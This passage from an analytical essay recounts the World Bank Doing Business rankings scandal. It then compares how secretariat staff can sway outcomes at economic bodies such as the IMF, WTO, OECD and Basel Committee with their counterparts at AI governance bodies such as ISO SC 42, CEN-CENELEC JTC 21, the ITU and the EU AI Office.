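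Those named dispute much of this. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it, though he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no proof that he ordered improper changes. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes her statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. By then she was head of the IMF, whose Executive Board considered the matter that October and kept her in the post.

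Djankov denied revising the 2018 report and said he did not remember an email in which he approved the changes. The investigators did not believe him, citing emails, other witnesses and the Bank's building entry records. He defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms and said two other senior officials had given the instruction to change Saudi Arabia's data. Those officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose its place.

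If the findings are right, *Doing Business* shows two kinds of influence that would be hard to separate statistically. In the Chinese case, the analysts proposed a rank of 85th, a powerful member wanted a better one, and senior staff secured it without any recorded threat. In the Azerbaijani case, a senior official acted on his own distrust of a government and overruled the analysts. Azerbaijan is therefore the clearer example of staff getting what they wanted, although it was one official's view and not the secretariat's.

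Written rules might have made both harder. Employees said that Djankov broke the Bank's policy when he introduced a new scoring method weeks before publication, but nobody could produce the policy in writing. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had warned earlier that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

### The economic and AI bodies compared

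The table compares these three institutions with the IMF, the WTO and the AI bodies on the arrangements that could give staff influence. It does not measure how much influence staff have.

| | Economic bodies | AI bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the draft | IMF and World Bank: staff, who negotiate with the borrower. WTO: staff and panellists. OECD tax: the Secretariat. Basel: supervisors' working groups | SC 42 and JTC 21: experts and editors. ITU: members and companies. OECD: staff with outside advisers. Network: member institutes. UN panel: scientists, with three drafters. AI Office: its own staff |
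| Who holds the data | IMF: governments and staff. *Doing Business*: staff. WTO: the countries in the dispute. OECD tax: governments and companies. Basel: banks and supervisors | Mostly the developers. The Network's institutes have their own test results, and the AI Office receives what the law makes providers report |
| Money or sanction | IMF and World Bank: loans. WTO: permission for the winner to retaliate. OECD tax and Basel: none until countries change their own laws | AI Office: fines. JTC 21: a presumption of compliance with EU law. Others: none |
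| How members review the work | IMF and World Bank: their Boards approve loans. WTO: governments adopt a ruling unless all of them reject it. OECD tax and Basel: consensus | SC 42 and JTC 21: comments and ballots. ITU and OECD: governments' committees. Network: agreement among institutes. UN panel: no approval of findings. AI Office: governments comment on guidelines |
| Who employs the staff | The organisation itself, except in Basel, where members lend most of them | SC 42: the American standards body. JTC 21: the Danish one. ITU and OECD: the organisation. Network: each institute. UN panel: several UN bodies. AI Office: the Commission |
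| Outside check | IMF: Independent Evaluation Office. World Bank: its own evaluators and, in 2021, a law firm. WTO: appeals, until 2019. OECD tax and Basel: public consultation and national lawmakers | JTC 21: the Commission's review. AI Office: EU courts and the Ombudsman. SC 42: appeals within ISO and IEC. Others: mostly academics, campaigners and journalists |

Staff are in charge of the draft more often in the economic bodies than in the AI ones. Basel is the exception among the economic bodies, and its history shows the least sign of staff influence. In the standards committees, the equivalent of an IMF mission chief is a convenor or editor, who is not normally a secretariat employee.

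The difference in data is larger. *Doing Business* staff collected information from people in each country, scored it and kept the tables, so they could change a ranking without a government noticing. OECD staff publish what AI companies write about themselves, so they can affect the questions but have no private scores to adjust. The testing institutes are closer to the *Doing Business* team, because they choose how to score their own tests, which few outsiders can repeat.

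Unlike nearly every other body in its column, the AI Office can sanction companies directly. Basel's rules, by contrast, have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The presumption of compliance works more like a reward than a sanction.

On paper, review by members looks stricter in the AI committees than at the IMF, whose Board rarely redrafts a loan's conditions. SC 42's members can comment line by line and then vote, but this helps little if a country has nobody free to read the draft. Critics say the OECD's consensus rule has a similar weakness. In *The last chance* (2026), for example, the Tax Justice Network complains that the OECD's tax body has no voting mechanism, does not explain its decisions and gives most countries no meaningful voice.

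Employment terms affect which staff can object. Some of the *Doing Business* team were on short-term contracts and feared that objecting would cost them their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States. Secondees in Basel have an employer to return to, which may make them more willing to challenge the chairman but more cautious about opposing their own central bank. The same is probably true of institute staff in the Network.

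The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, created in 2001, is the most developed of the outside checks. It works separately from the managing director's staff, so it can criticise past lending without permission from the people who arranged it. It is only partly outside, because it reports to the Executive Board, which approved the loans. It reviews policies after the event. As far as public records show, no AI body in the table has an equivalent office devoted to its AI work.

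Such an office might not have caught the changes to *Doing Business*, which came to light because employees reported them. Machen and colleagues recommended written methods, regular outside audits, protection against retaliation and giving researchers the underlying data. Of these, publishing the data would probably help the testing institutes most, because other evaluators could redo the scoring. The institutes would still have to withhold questions that could help someone build a weapon or that developers could train on.

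### Are AI secretariats weaker, or freer?

One argument is that AI secretariats must be weaker than economic ones because they have no loans, sanctions or data of their own. Loans clearly help, since an IMF mission chief can use money to back a demand for a new tax, while an ITU official who wants a government to use a particular test can only recommend it.

The histories suggest that money matters less for influencing a text than for getting governments to act on it. OECD staff had no loans to offer, yet their design shaped a draft treaty four years later. The *Doing Business* ranking carried no loan or penalty of its own, but Chinese and Saudi officials cared enough to complain to the Bank's president. Staff could have influence there because they controlled a ranking in which governments wanted to look good.

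The lack of data is therefore the more serious weakness. If OECD staff could test AI models themselves and publish a ranking, companies and their home governments would take a close interest in the OECD's scoring methods. Because they can't, staff depend on what developers tell them. Most of this argument does not apply to the AI Office, which can impose fines and has a legal right to information. The testing institutes are a partial exception because some have access to models.

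The opposite argument is that AI secretariats are freer because fewer of their members can check a technical text. This may well be true of a small country in SC 42, whose only expert cannot follow every working group. It is less convincing for the Network, where every member is, or has, a technical institute. Also, when governments can't check a text, the freedom goes to the people who write it, and in the standards committees those are usually the experts, not the secretariat.

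The ability to check also depends on whether anyone can estimate a clause's effects. In October 2017 an analyst estimated that a floor of 72.5% would raise the risk-weighted assets of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%, compared with 17% for a floor of 75%. Finance ministries could therefore see what was at stake in choosing between them. By contrast, nobody can easily estimate how much money or how many accidents depend on whether an AI developer "shall" or "should" keep test records for five years. Ministers are unlikely to intervene over that verb, so the editor has more discretion than the difficulty of the subject alone would suggest. A compute threshold is easier to check, because governments can at least count the models above it.

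Secrecy, as well as technical difficulty, protects staff from checks. The data behind *Doing Business*, such as the number of days needed to register a company, was much easier to understand than a language model, but staff could still change it because outsiders could not see the tables. If an AI body published its drafts and calculations, a few capable members, companies or academics could check them on behalf of the rest.

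Neither argument has been properly tested on AI bodies. Most plausibly, their staff are fairly free to decide details whose cost nobody has estimated, but have little power to make anyone follow the result. A researcher could test whether staff have this freedom by comparing how often members amend clauses with an obvious cost, such as a mandatory outside audit, with how often they amend equally technical clauses without one.

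### The nearest economic counterpart of each AI body

SC 42 most resembles the Basel Committee, because members' experts do the drafting and a small secretariat manages the process. But supervisors write the Basel Committee's rules, and banks lobby it and send it comments, whereas AI companies' employees sit in SC 42's working groups. The secondees in Basel's secretariat also come from several members, while a single national body runs SC 42's secretariat.

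JTC 21 has much the same structure, but its small drafting group of October 2025 is closer to the OECD's tax Secretariat. In both cases a few people wrote a text to rescue a late negotiation. The OECD put the Secretariat's name on the cover and warned that members had not agreed to the text. JTC 21's drafts go out as the committee's own, which makes it harder to see what the small group contributed. The Commission can also refuse a finished standard, and no one has a similar power in the OECD's tax work.

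The Network also resembles Basel in that national authorities use it to agree on technical methods that have no legal force. Basel's 45 members have promised to implement its standards, and they review one another's progress. If its experts can't agree on a number, the governors who oversee Basel can settle it. The Network has ten members, no permanent secretariat and no such group to break a deadlock.

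The OECD's AI reporting framework is more like *Doing Business* than the OECD's own tax negotiations, because staff ask standard questions and publish comparable answers. But the framework does not rank anyone, which removes the strongest motive for altering the answers. That motive would arise if the OECD began to score companies, especially if it also sold them or their governments advice on how to improve.

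The OECD's tax Secretariat is probably the best match for the ITU. Both have permanent staff who can organise, publish and propose but need governments to adopt the result. But the OECD had decades of tax expertise and a forum that governments had chosen for the negotiation. The ITU competes with ISO, IEC and others to write the same AI standards, so a government that dislikes its text can use another body's.

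The UN's scientific panel resembles a WTO dispute panel in that part-time experts put their names to a report that permanent staff help write, under a deadline that makes the help hard to refuse. But a WTO panel decides whether a country has broken the rules, so the losing government has a strong reason to look for mistakes in its reasoning. The UN panel's description of AI risks doesn't rule against any government, so a questionable paragraph may attract less scrutiny.

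The AI Office most resembles the staff of the IMF. Both prepare technical decisions for political leaders who probably cannot check every calculation, and both have real power over those who must comply. But the IMF uses that power on governments that need money, while the AI Office uses it on companies that can challenge its decisions in court. A company the size of Google can also afford more lawyers and engineers than the AI Office can, an advantage that a government negotiating with an IMF mission seldom has.
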